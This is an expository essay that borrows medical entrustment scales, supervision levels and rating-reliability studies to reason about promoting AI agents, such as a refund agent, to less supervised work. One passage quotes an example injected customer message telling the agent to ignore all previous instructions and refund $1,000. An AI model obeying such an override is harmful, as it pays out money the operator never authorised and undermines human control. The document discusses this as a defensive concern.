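# Entrustment scales from medical and professional training as a model for promoting AI agents

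## Graded supervision and the decision to promote an AI agent

Graded supervision means giving a newcomer authority over a piece of work in steps, each based on what other people have seen the newcomer do. Hospitals depend on it. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) who is learning to do lumbar punctures may at first do them only with a senior colleague in the room. Similarly, a shop might let an AI system draft replies to customers who want refunds, while a member of staff reads every draft, sends the reply and pays the refund. Eventually someone has to judge whether the work observed so far justifies letting the resident do the procedure without the senior colleague in the room, or letting the system send replies that nobody has read.

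Some teaching hospitals let residents perform a procedure without a supervisor present once they have done it a set number of times. One example is the lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle into the lower back to collect some of the fluid that surrounds the brain and spinal cord. Under the University of Wisconsin's *Supervision Policy* for child neurology, a supervisor is present for a resident's first three punctures. After three successful ones, the resident may perform them without a supervisor present, subject to review afterwards, and may supervise other trainees. Creighton University's *Resident Supervision* (2019), a policy for neurology residents, sets the number at five. Neither university gives a reason for its number. The permission covers only that procedure. The same Wisconsin resident must take part in treatment decisions for at least 20 stroke patients before giving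 a clot-dissolving drug without a supervisor at the bedside.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product and engineering teams, recommends that people oversee sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It doesn't specify how many refunds would be enough to establish that confidence.

In both cases, promotion means letting a person or an AI system do a given task with less supervision than before, with or without a change in job title.

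### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. OpenAI does not count a simple chatbot as an agent, because it answers questions without controlling the steps of a task. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a given text in a fitting way.

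The software around the model runs it in a loop. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software gives the model the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up the order. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, something fails, or the run reaches the developers' limit on turns.

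Some of an agent's tools only fetch information, such as the date of a purchase, while others take actions, such as sending an email or moving money. A shop can give an agent the tools that fetch information and hold back the ones that act, which makes it practical to widen the agent's authority a little at a time.

### The permission ladder

A permission ladder is an ordered set of levels of authority for an agent. A simple one for the refund agent has four rungs.

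| Rung | What the agent does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Looks up the order and writes a proposed reply | Read and correct every draft, send the reply, pay the refund |
| Act after approval | Prepares the reply and the payment, then waits | Approve or refuse each one before anything goes out |
| Act, with review afterwards | Sends the reply, pays the refund and records both | Check the records later, all of them or a sample |
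| Act alone | Sends replies and pays refunds | Step in only when a complaint or an alarm reaches them |

The biggest step is arguably from the second rung to the third, because after it a person can no longer stop a mistake before it reaches a customer and can only find it and try to undo it. How much that matters depends on the task. The shop can absorb a wrong refund of a few pounds, but it cannot take back an email that discloses someone else's address. OpenAI suggests that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects can be reversed, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. An agent may well be on different rungs for different tasks, like the Wisconsin resident.

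The shop can hold an agent at a given level of supervision by instructing it not to pay refunds or by withholding the payment tool. Withholding the tool is the stronger control, because an agent with no means of paying cannot issue a refund whatever a customer writes. The instruction works only if the model follows it, and customers can write messages that make this less likely. OpenAI gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore all its previous instructions and refund $1,000.

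Research on automation has long used scales like these. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and says the levels of driving automation are also based on it. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. A shop's agent that needs approval only for refunds above £50 would be roughly at this level. At the observer level, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch.

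The same level name can mean different things on different scales. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces both this scale and an older one by Morris and colleagues. On the older scale, "consultant" is the role of the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it. On the newer scale, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while it leads the work. A company that says its agent is "at the consultant level" could therefore mean that the agent leads the work or that it contributes only when asked.

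The TrustX framework calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. Setting those controls is separate from deciding whether a particular agent has earned a particular level. Medical educators have worked for decades on how to make that decision for human trainees, but a deployed agent differs from a trainee in one respect that bears directly on their methods.

### Weights, instructions and memory

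A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve. Once a company puts the model to work, the adjusting normally stops, and the software uses the weights to compute each reply without changing them.

Suppose a clerk tells the refund agent on Monday that the shop never refunds gift cards. The agent will probably handle gift cards correctly for the rest of that exchange, because the clerk's words are now part of the text the model is working from. The model's weights are the same as before, although this can look a lot like learning, and OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes agents as adapting mid-task to the information they come across. When a new exchange begins on Tuesday, the clerk's words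 are gone unless a person or software has saved them.

They could go into the agent's instructions, which the operator (here the shop) writes and the software gives the model at the start of every task. They could also go into a stored memory, a collection of notes from earlier work that the software searches, adding notes to the text when they seem relevant. An operator can edit either in minutes, and some agents write their own memory notes. Both kinds of change can make the agent's work better or worse by the next day. If a note wrongly records that gift cards are refundable, the agent will keep repeating the error until someone deletes the note.

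Changing a model's weights takes further training, usually by the model's maker. The maker may use records of past mistakes to train a new version, which the operator then switches to. A company could retrain a model every night on the day's corrections, but ordinarily the model handles its thousandth refund with the same weights it used for the first.

An agent's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour: the model version, instructions, memory, tools and permissions. A promotion changes the permissions. Unlike a medical resident, who always changes between promotion decisions, an agent can be frozen, meaning that its model, instructions and stored memory stay the same from one decision to the next.

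### From time served to demonstrated competence

For much of its history, medicine judged whether a newcomer was ready by time served or by reputation, or hardly judged it at all. Custers and ten Cate (2018), in *The History of Medical Education in Europe and the United States*, warn against reading modern ideas back into this past, since for centuries nobody had a concept of competence. In the early modern period, academic physicians at Leiden spent about two years on preparatory study and two on medicine, then sat an examination in theory and defended a set of theorems in public. Surgeons, who ranked below physicians, already had to pass a practical test. An apprentice in the Amsterdam guild trained for five years and then had to make lancets and show that he could let blood and open a skull.

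Hospital training in the twentieth century was in some ways further from such a test than guild training had been. Custers and ten Cate describe how the American physician Lewis Thomas trained as an intern in 1937 and 1938. He spent nine months at the bottom of the hierarchy doing laboratory work for thirty patients, then moved up and began giving orders, and became house physician "automatically after fifteen months of duty". There was no examination, and an intern could not fail except through illness or accident. An intern's reputation was at stake, though, and it depended on how the pneumonia patients did. The custom for procedures was "see one, do one, teach one", in which trainees watched a senior colleague a few times and then tried the procedure themselves.

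Promoting trainees after a fixed time produces people of differing ability, because people learn at different speeds. Ten Cate (2017), in *Competency-Based Postgraduate Medical Education*, credits this point to Carroll, who argued in 1963 that each learner should have as much time as it takes to reach the goal. At a symposium in 1969, Hilliard Jason likewise argued that medical training should hold achievement constant and let time vary. In 1978 McGaghie and colleagues used the idea in a report for the World Health Organization, defining the product of medical training as someone able to practise at a stated level of proficiency.

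Regulators took up competency-based training about twenty years later. In the 1990s, Canada introduced a national framework of the roles a specialist must fill. In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programmes, approved six "core competencies" in 1999, among them medical knowledge, professionalism and communication. In 2013 it began introducing Milestones, which describe the stages a resident should pass through on the way to competence. The change is far from complete. Most programmes still have a fixed length, and ACGME's *Competency-Based Medical Education* (2025) says that time is "too often used as a proxy for competence".

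The lists of competencies described people in general terms, but a supervisor on a ward has to decide what work to hand over. "Ethical conduct toward patients", for example, is a quality every doctor needs, not a task that a supervisor can assign to a resident. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed the entrustable professional activity, or EPA, to reconnect the lists to the workplace. An EPA is a defined unit of professional work that supervisors can hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor give the example "managing patients with cataract" and describe the purpose of EPAs as linking growing proficiency to growing autonomy. Previously, examiners dealt with competence and whoever was on duty dealt with supervision. The EPA ties both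 to the same task, and a scale of supervision levels then shows how independently the trainee may do it.

### What supervision is for

Close supervision is expensive, and people accept the expense for three reasons. The most obvious is to protect those the work serves. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) requires the level of supervision to fit the patient's condition as well as the resident's training and ability, so a resident who works alone with a stable patient may have a senior at the bedside for a very sick one. At the shop, the clerk who reads a draft before it goes out protects both the customer and the shop's money.

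Supervision also gives an organisation evidence about the newcomer. ACGME requires supervising doctors to stay with a resident long enough to assess the resident's knowledge and skills and to delegate the right amount of authority. The shop gets its evidence from the record of which drafts the clerks sent unchanged, corrected or threw away. Gathering evidence can conflict with protecting patients and customers. A senior doctor who takes over the needle at the first hesitation protects the patient, but never finds out whether the resident would have managed. Likewise, a clerk who fixes a draft without recording the change helps that customer, but the shop learns nothing more about its agent.

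Supervision also lets the newcomer learn. ACGME expects it to develop the skills, knowledge and attitudes that a resident needs for unsupervised practice. The proposed 2026 revision of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)*, which would take effect in July 2028, keeps graded authority under supervision as a core tenet. Residents learn by doing, so supervisors can also be too cautious. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* warns that supervisors who hand over work carelessly endanger patients, but that those who hold back too much may stunt the trainee's progress toward working alone.

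The comparison with AI agents is weakest when it comes to learning. A resident whose senior corrects the angle of the needle can apply that correction to the next patient. When a clerk corrects an agent's draft, the correction normally affects only that exchange, unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions or memory or the developer trains a new version of the model.

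## How medical training ties tasks to levels of supervision

Ten Cate and Taylor count a task as an entrustable professional activity (EPA) only if it has a clear beginning and end, other people can observe the work and measure the result, and only qualified people may do it. Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015) write in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* that an EPA can be as small as measuring and reporting a blood pressure or as large as managing a ward.

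Ten Cate and Taylor add that the work must be something that "does not have to be checked again". When a student nurse takes a temperature and records it, the task meets this test if nobody double-checks the reading. A medical student's ranking of a patient's possible diagnoses does not meet it if a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it. Ranking them may be an excellent exercise, but the student has not yet contributed to the patient's care. By this test, the activity to entrust to the refund agent would be answering refund requests, while drafting replies for a clerk to check would be an exercise.

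### Competencies and milestones

Competencies, the personal qualities on the older lists, are easy to confuse with EPAs. A surgical programme that lists gallbladder removal as a competency has named an operation without specifying what the surgeon must be good at. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest that this could include manual skill, decision making and perhaps the ability to discuss with the patient whether to operate.

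American residency programmes must also rate every resident on the ACGME's Milestones, which usually divide each competency into five stages of development. A supervisor can't tell from a rating of three for communication whether to leave the room during a lumbar puncture. Ten Cate (2016), in *Entrustment as Assessment*, therefore starts from the task, with the supervisor asking first whether the trainee can do it without supervision, and then why or why not. If a trainee can't yet do a lumbar puncture in a child unsupervised, the reason would probably be a weakness in technical skill, collaboration or communication, the competencies ten Cate lists for that task.

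Programmes can show these links in a grid, with EPAs along one side and competencies along the other. In a sample grid that ten Cate and Taylor reproduce, communication is necessary for requesting an organ donation, while medical expertise is only useful.

Family medicine training in South Africa used to rest on five broad standards and a list of 245 clinical skills. Mash, Jenkins and Naidoo (2024), in *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa*, describe how the country's universities redefined the specialty's work as 22 EPAs, among them "managing pregnant women" and "leading a clinical team". They found no correct number of EPAs, but too few would not do justice to the work and too many would be hard for trainers to assess.

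### The eight parts of a full description

Ten Cate and Taylor recommend describing each EPA in eight parts, because a title alone doesn't ensure that trainees, supervisors and later employers understand it the same way. For example, in *Development and consensus of entrustable professional activities for final-year medical students* (2022), Weissenbacher, Bolz and colleagues in Leipzig wrote five EPAs for anaesthesia and revised them with outside education experts. One covers inducing general anaesthesia, which means making a patient unconscious before an operation and taking over the patient's breathing. The Leipzig description has no section on risks or expiry, so the entries for those two parts are illustrative.

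| Part | Entry for inducing general anaesthesia |
|---|---|
| Title | Induction of general anaesthesia in a fasting adult who is healthy or has only mild illness, for a low-risk procedure |
| Specification and limitations | Includes checking the patient's identity and the equipment, briefing the team, giving the drugs, ventilating by mask, placing a breathing tube or similar device and setting the ventilator. Excludes emergencies, patients under 18, patients who have not fasted, more serious illness and airways that look difficult |
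| Risks in case of failure | Brain damage or death from lack of oxygen; stomach contents entering the lungs; a severe reaction to a drug |
| Most relevant competencies | Medical expert, communicator, collaborator, professional |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Doses and side effects of the drugs; signs that the tube is in the right place; opening an airway by hand; asking for help immediately if necessary |
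| Sources of evidence | A structured oral examination, discussions of cases, short observations of the student at work |
| Level expected at this stage | By the end of medical school, the student does the whole task with the supervisor in the room |
| Expiry if not practised | After a year without practice, the student again does the task jointly with the supervisor |

The title names a general activity because a formal decision covers every patient who fits the description. The title also has to be unambiguous. Ten Cate and Taylor object to the title "Give or receive a patient handover" because a trainee who qualifies should be able to do both.

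In the Leipzig example, much of the safety comes from the limitations. A student may become quite good at anaesthetising healthy, fasting adults and still not be allowed to anaesthetise an emergency patient with a full stomach. Some limits depend on the place. An obstetrics resident trusted with complex deliveries at a general hospital may move to a referral centre where nearly all the patients are highly complex. Ten Cate and Taylor would have the new hospital supervise this resident more closely for a while, even though the written description of the task is the same.

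The section on risks is included because assessors tend to consider how a decision will affect the trainee and forget about future patients. Ten Cate and Taylor give the example of cataract surgery, where the risks include a torn lens capsule during the operation, a detached retina afterwards, patient anxiety and unnecessary cost.

The fifth part can include a minimum number of procedures. Ten Cate and Taylor accept this minimum as a condition for considering a trainee, but they reject the idea that reaching it proves skill. Creighton, which requires five lumbar punctures, and Wisconsin, which requires three successful ones, seem to come fairly close to assuming that it does.

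The guide calls for several sources of evidence, because a single observation or test is not enough for a lasting decision. The medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations for most of its smaller EPAs. "Satisfactory" means the teacher would be happy for the student to work with the supervisor outside the room.

A trainee's expected level of supervision differs from task to task. In a sample portfolio for a four-year programme, a resident works unsupervised on one activity from early in the second year and on another only at the end of the fourth. Trainees who think they are ready sooner can ask for promotion.

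Entrustment expires because skills fade. Directors of surgical programmes told researchers that residents return from one to three years of research with markedly weaker skills. Some activities need practice every week or month, while others can go a few years without it. Doctors whose entrustment has expired can stop doing the activity or work under supervision until they are trusted again. A training programme cannot enforce this on its graduates, so the expiry date is only a signal to them and their employers. In South Africa, entrustment usually lasts until the end of training, so expiry will rarely affect a trainee.

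Hospitals do not have to write all of this from scratch. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a 2025 guide for the training of medical physicists, recommends the same eight parts and describes six of them as suitable for standard wording across programmes. The other two, the sources of evidence and the expected level, may have to fit local conditions.

In 2022 Weissenbacher and colleagues wrote that no data yet showed that EPAs make students more competent or benefit patients. They also found that the experts found it hardest to agree on the level of supervision, partly because German rules hold licensed doctors responsible for what final-year students do.

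### Five levels of supervision

The usual scale has five levels, and each is a permission. For a lumbar puncture on a ward, they work out roughly as follows.

| Level | What the trainee may do | What changes on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | A qualified colleague does the puncture |
| 2 | Act under direct supervision | The trainee does it while the supervisor stands in the room, ready to take over |
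| 3 | Act under indirect supervision | The supervisor can see other patients but must be able to come quickly |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | No supervisor waits nearby, and the trainee reports afterwards |
| 5 | Supervise others | The trainee can be the supervisor in the room for a more junior colleague |

The move from level 2 to level 3 resembles the refund agent's move from needing approval before it acts to having its actions reviewed afterwards. A supervisor in the room can notice a badly angled needle and stop the trainee. Once the supervisor has left, the trainee gets help only if they recognise the problem and call.

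In these terms, the Wisconsin policy moves a resident from level 2 to level 3 or 4, depending on how near the supervisor stays, after three successful punctures. It grants level 5 at the same time. Three punctures are little evidence for these promotions, especially to level 5, because supervising a procedure takes abilities that performing it does not.

Real supervision is less tidy than the table. *Bridging the gap* studied how senior doctors supervise doctors in their first year after medical school. The senior doctors described keeping a new doctor on a "short leash" at first by assessing patients together. Later they let the new doctor see patients alone, but suggested beforehand what to ask and what to look out for. This counts as indirect supervision, although the supervisor has already done some of the thinking.

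Programmes also draw the boundaries in different places. In South Africa, the level depends on where the supervisor is: beside the trainee at level 2, in the same facility at level 3 and possibly off-site at level 4. Only level 5 means the trainee needs no supervision. "Level 4" on a certificate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale the programme used.

### Why some programmes split the levels

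A final-year student may spend the whole year at level 2, and a five-level scale would then record no progress. The Leipzig scale divides that level in two. At 2a the student and supervisor do the task together, and at 2b the student does it alone while the supervisor watches.

Level 3 also covers a wide range. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a scheme for radiation technologists in Taiwan that divides the level into three. The supervisor, who is outside the room, checks every item of the trainee's work at 3a, only the key items at 3b, and key items only if needed at 3c. These sublevels let the programme reduce its checks gradually after the supervisor has left the room. A shop could do something similar with its refund agent by first reviewing every payment afterwards, and later only the large ones.

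There seems to be no agreed number of levels. *Working with entrustable professional activities in clinical education in undergraduate medical education*, a review of 36 articles, found that some medical schools had reduced the scale to a yes or no, while others had expanded it to as many as nine stages. Finer steps help students track their progress, while a yes or no suits a supervisor deciding whether to leave the room. Ten Cate and Taylor accordingly expect day-to-day decisions to involve fine distinctions, and formal decisions to concern only the moves to levels 3, 4 and 5.

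### Help needed today and supervision needed next time

After watching a resident perform a lumbar puncture, a supervisor can use a backward-looking scale to record how much help the resident needed, or a forward-looking scale to recommend how closely to supervise the resident next time.

Surgeons developed two of the best-known backward-looking scales. On the Zwisch scale, the senior surgeon chooses between "show and tell", "active help", "passive help" and "supervision only". The Ottawa scale, or O-SCORE, has five points, from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* describes such scales as recording what the senior doctor did rather than felt. This is an advantage because two people in the same operating room can probably agree on who held the instrument. The advantage is smaller at the top of the Ottawa scale, because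 a surgeon who writes "I did not need to be there" is judging what would have happened in their absence.

The five supervision levels are usually used to judge how much supervision a trainee should have in the future. In the occupational therapy study *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, teachers had to imagine supervising the same trainee again in a similar situation and choose how they would assign the task. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* reproduces an American form for medical students that likewise concerns the student's "next patient encounter".

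The same performance can score high on one kind of scale and low on the other. Suppose a resident does a lumbar puncture on a calm, slim patient and gets clear fluid at the first attempt, without help from the supervisor standing by. The Ottawa rating is 5. But if the supervisor has never seen this resident deal with a patient who moves, or with a needle that keeps hitting bone, they may still want to be in the room next time, which would make the forward-looking rating level 2.

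The reverse can also happen. A second resident fails twice at a lumbar puncture on a patient with a badly curved spine, then stops and asks the supervisor to take over. The backward-looking rating is low because the supervisor did the puncture. But the resident followed the Royal Children's Hospital's *Lumbar puncture* guideline, which recommends referring to a senior colleague after two unsuccessful attempts. A supervisor who has seen the resident manage ordinary cases well might reasonably recommend level 3 or even 4 for the next puncture.

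*Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* examined cases that trainees and their supervisors had rated differently. Some supervisors were considering how the trainee would cope with complications that had not occurred, which the trainee had not considered. The trainees may not have known what could go wrong. The form's question, "What level of supervision does the trainee require for THIS case overall?", may also have contributed. The capitals suggest the case just finished, but the present tense could also apply to the next one. The study favours using the scale consistently to judge what supervision the trainee will need in future.

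A promotion is a decision about future work, so a forward-looking rating informs it more directly. *Assessing Trainees and Making Entrustment Decisions* (2020) criticises some scales for being only weakly connected to the decisions they are supposed to inform. *Scales, numbers, and words to support entrustment decisions about trainees* (Burch, de Graaf and colleagues, 2024) reports a shift towards scales of readiness for future work. These scales require the supervisor to guess how the trainee will perform. A backward-looking rating is based on how much help the trainee received, but that also depends on how hard the case was and how quickly the supervisor tends to step in.

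Supervisors can improve the guess by asking about what they haven't seen. Ten Cate and Taylor describe a structured conversation that covers what the trainee would do, the background knowledge behind it, the risks, and how the trainee would respond if the patient or the findings were unusual. One question they suggest is "What will you do when you don't know what to do?"

The shop's log records its refund agent's past work. If clerks sent nearly all the drafts unchanged, the agent needed little help with the requests it received. If no customer has sent a forged receipt yet, the log contains no evidence of how the agent would handle one.

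### Decisions for one case and decisions that last

Ad hoc entrustment is an on-the-spot decision about one case. Clinical teachers make such decisions all day, often without noticing. Ten Cate and Taylor give the example of a senior doctor who tells a resident in the evening, "You go assess and admit this patient," and adds that if the patient is stable, they can review the case in the morning. Ten Cate and colleagues give some of the questions behind these decisions, such as "Can I leave the room/ward to come back later?" and whether the supervisor will be able to rely tomorrow on what the trainee writes in the record tonight.

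How much supervision a trainee needs for a task depends on the patient, the trainee and the circumstances, including how urgent the work is and who else is free. Each decision applies only to the case at hand. A resident who admitted a patient alone on a quiet Tuesday may have to wait for the supervisor on Wednesday if the patient is sicker or the supervisor has never met the resident.

Summative entrustment is the formal, lasting kind. Ten Cate and Taylor's example is "from now on you may always see these patients on your own". The programme's director or its clinical competency committee normally makes this decision, using evidence from several people and occasions. Ten Cate requires integrity, reliability and humility as well as competence, and humility includes asking for help when necessary.

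An examination result records an ability but need not change anything on the ward. A resident could pass a test on lumbar punctures and still do them with a supervisor in the room. Ten Cate argues that a summative decision also gives the resident the right to do the procedure without a supervisor, and so without having to persuade whoever is on shift, along with a duty to contribute to care by doing it. Once the ward stops keeping a supervisor free for the resident's lumbar punctures, it presumably has to be able to count on the resident when a patient needs the procedure.

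The decision also affects supervisors. If a senior doctor leaves a resident alone on a hunch and a patient is harmed, the senior doctor has little to justify that choice. Jonker et al. (2024) argue in *Entrustment with health care tasks* that a sound summative process makes the shift in responsibility and accountability defensible and supports supervisors in choosing the appropriate level of supervision.

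The right is limited because the hospital still oversees a trainee at level 4. A programme can record its decision in a certificate, which ten Cate and Taylor call a statement of awarded responsibility, but the certificate may have no legal force. Ten Cate thinks full summative entrustment would require regulators, insurers and patients to accept that a doctor still in training can be ready to take full responsibility for specific tasks.

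## How many observations a promotion needs

Whether Wisconsin's three lumbar punctures or Creighton's five are enough depends on how much one observed procedure reveals about the trainee. Researchers have estimated this from large collections of supervisors' ratings and found that a single rating reveals rather little. More ratings help, but much less if they all come from the same supervisor.

### What goes into one rating

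Suppose a supervisor watches a resident do a lumbar puncture and gives a 3 out of 5. That score depends partly on the resident's skill and partly on how strict the supervisor is with everyone. The supervisor may also react to this resident in particular, perhaps by reading slow, careful movements as uncertainty when a colleague would read them as good judgement, or through bias against a group the resident belongs to. The score may also be lower because the patient had a badly curved spine or the resident had a bad morning.

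Researchers can't separate these influences in a single rating, but they can with thousands of ratings if many trainees have had several assessors and many assessors have rated several trainees. The usual method, generalisability theory, splits the total variation in the ratings into a share for each influence.

Siau, Crossley and colleagues (2019), in *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy*, did this for the whole of the United Kingdom. In a gastroscopy, the operator passes a camera through the patient's mouth to examine the gullet, the stomach and the start of the intestine. A trainer should assess at least one in ten of a trainee's training procedures, and the two should agree on each assessment before the procedure starts, so that they can't choose only the ones that went well. The assessor gives an overall rating from 1 (needs maximal supervision)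 to 4 (competent for unsupervised practice). Over 18 months, 1,254 assessors at 275 centres completed 10,086 assessments of 987 trainees.

| Source of variation in the overall rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences in ability between trainees | 31% |
| Assessor strictness: some assessors rate everyone lower than others do | 8% |
| Assessor subjectivity: an assessor rates one particular trainee higher or lower than that assessor's strictness would explain | 18% |
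| Variation from case to case | 43% |

So less than a third of the variation came from the trainees' ability. The last share is everything the other three do not explain, but Siau and colleagues think most of it comes from the same trainee doing better on some cases than on others.

### The reliability calculation

Averaging several ratings reduces error, but assessor error shrinks only with more assessors and case-to-case error only with more cases. If three assessors each watch a trainee do three different cases, nine in all, the two assessor effects (0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26) fall to a third of their original size and the case-to-case variation falls to a ninth. The trainee's own 0.31 doesn't shrink, because the same trainee did all nine procedures.

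The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from real differences between trainees. For three assessors with three observations each, it is

0.31 / (0.31 + 0.26/3 + 0.43/9) = 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.087 + 0.048) ≈ 0.70

Assessment specialists generally accept a reliability of 0.70 for assessments during training. Siau and colleagues give 0.80 as the acceptable level for a summative assessment, which is closer to a promotion.

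With a single assessor, the 0.26 stays the same however many procedures that person watches. Twenty observations give 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.26 + 0.43/20), or about 0.52, and an unlimited number would give only 0.31 / 0.57, or 0.54. Two assessors halve the 0.26 to 0.13. With twenty observations each they reach 0.69, and with an unlimited number they would reach just over 0.70. The study's own estimates, some of which differ from these by 0.01 because of rounding, include the following.

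| Assessors | 1 observation each | 3 each | 10 each | 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Six observations by six different people (0.73) are therefore better evidence than forty by two people (0.69). Only 119 of the 987 trainees had at least three forms from each of at least three assessors. The certification rules required at least 20 forms, and Siau and colleagues recommend also requiring three assessors in the later stages of training.

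The amount of practice a trainee needs is separate from the amount of evidence needed to judge them. Average scores reached the standard for technical skill after 150 to 174 gastroscopies. They reached the standard for overall competence only after 225 to 249, more than the 200 the rules required, because skills such as writing reports and planning treatment came later. A trainee could have plenty of reliable evidence on record and still not be ready, or could become ready before there is enough evidence to show it.

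### Estimates from other specialties

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan on a five-level supervision scale. Differences between residents accounted for 26.9% of the variation, rater strictness for 10.8%, the match between rater and resident for 10.4% and the unexplained remainder for 40.1%, which are similar to the British shares. Supervisors rated residents 0.34 of a level lower on complex cases, but allowing for this only reduced the remainder to 39.1%. Labelling cases "routine" or "complex" therefore seems to miss much of what makes performance vary from one day to the next.

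Chen and colleagues also distinguish between putting residents in the right order and placing each one at the right level. Strict raters can leave the order roughly intact while pushing everyone they rate below the line for promotion. Ten ratings by three raters came out at 0.77 for order but only 0.65 for level. For promotion the second figure matters more, because the supervisor has to decide whether this resident can work alone, whatever the others can do. (The British calculation is of this kind, since it counts strictness as error.)

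Reaching 0.80 for level took about 30 ratings, spread over six raters, six activities and four settings such as the ward and the operating room. With eight raters, 20 ratings were enough. Even at 0.80, the typical error was 0.28 of a level, so a resident's true standing could easily be half a level above or below the average rating. Of the 466 residents, 88% had 30 ratings, but only 71% had them spread widely enough. In the typical resident's file, 27% of the ratings came from one rater and just over half came from one setting.

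A small study of anaesthesia residents, *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment*, likewise found that assessing a wider range of activities can raise reliability without adding assessments. Twelve assessments by four supervisors gave a projected reliability of 0.70 when they covered three activities and 0.80 when they covered six. However, both studies estimate a resident's readiness across a whole specialty. Seeing a resident treat nosebleeds and vertigo improves the estimate of their general ability, but a supervisor deciding about one activity still needs to see that activity, preferably with different patients.

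In the United States, surgeons use a smartphone app called SIMPL. Within 72 hours of an operation, the senior surgeon and the trainee each rate how much autonomy the trainee had and how well the trainee performed, without seeing the other's answers. *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 356,038 of these evaluations, covering 4,616 trainees in 94 programmes. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a trainee needed ratings on 10 different procedures in the second year of residency, and on 17, 15 and 17 in the third, fourth and fifth. In the fifth year, about two thirds of trainees had ratings on fewer than 17 different procedures.

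Senior trainees need more ratings than junior ones. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because seniors are more alike and cluster around the threshold for independent work, so it takes more evidence to tell who is above it. All such coefficients depend partly on how much the trainees differ. The British gastroscopy trainees had done anywhere from fewer than 25 procedures to over 250, and some of the 31% must reflect the gap between beginners and near-experts. A committee comparing trainees who are all close to promotion would probably find the same ratings less reliable than the table suggests.

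The American numbers are also probably low. Sun and colleagues compared only cases of similar complexity, and their design could not estimate differences between senior surgeons, which accounted for a quarter of the variation in the British data. Williams and colleagues had earlier analyzed data from the same app and arrived at 60 ratings for autonomy and 40 for performance. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each study counted. The earlier study counted ratings, including repeated ratings of the same operation, and combined trainees of all years and cases of all difficulties.

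Medical students are harder still to tell apart. *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?* (Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues, 2024) reports 77 analyses of 53,565 assessments from seven institutions. In about three quarters of the analyses, differences between students accounted for less than 10% of the variation. The number of observations needed for a reliability of 0.70 ranged from 3 to more than 560, with a median of 60. Ryan and colleagues conclude that such assessments may be useful as feedback but are not consistently reliable enough for a high-stakes summative decision.

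Across these studies, a lasting decision needs somewhere between a dozen and several dozen observations, depending on the specialty, the stage of training and above all the spread of assessors. Lumbar puncture is a narrower task than any the studies examined and might need somewhat fewer, but none of them supports treating three or five observations as enough on their own.

### Agreement on the same case

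The studies above infer disagreement between assessors from ratings of different cases, because two supervisors rarely rate the same case. In the study from Taiwan, no encounter had more than one rater. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* obtained two ratings per case, but one came from the trainee. At three hospitals in Australia and New Zealand, 113 pairs of trainees and supervisors independently rated how much supervision a case required on a nine-point scale. The two ratings matched in 32% of cases and were within one point of each other in 66%.

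Trainees' and supervisors' ratings had a correlation of 0.71, but correlation can be high even when one side consistently rates lower. The intraclass correlation, which falls when that happens, was 0.67. Trainees rated themselves 0.7 of a point lower on average. In one case, the supervisor talked a trainee through an unfamiliar approach to a spinal anaesthetic after the first attempts had failed. Both were in the room, but the trainee considered the help crucial and chose a 2, while the supervisor thought it minimal and chose a 7.

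One hope for entrustment scales is that assessors will agree more when they rate a decision they make every day. *Can I leave the theatre?* (Weller, Misur and colleagues, 2014), a paper on more reliable assessment, takes its title from one such decision. *Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability* (Eltayar, Aref and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an orthopaedic department in Alexandria. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 1 when the scores match perfectly, was between 0.68 and 0.81 with entrustment scales, 0.54 with written descriptions of good and bad performance, and 0.27 when assessors relied on personal judgement.

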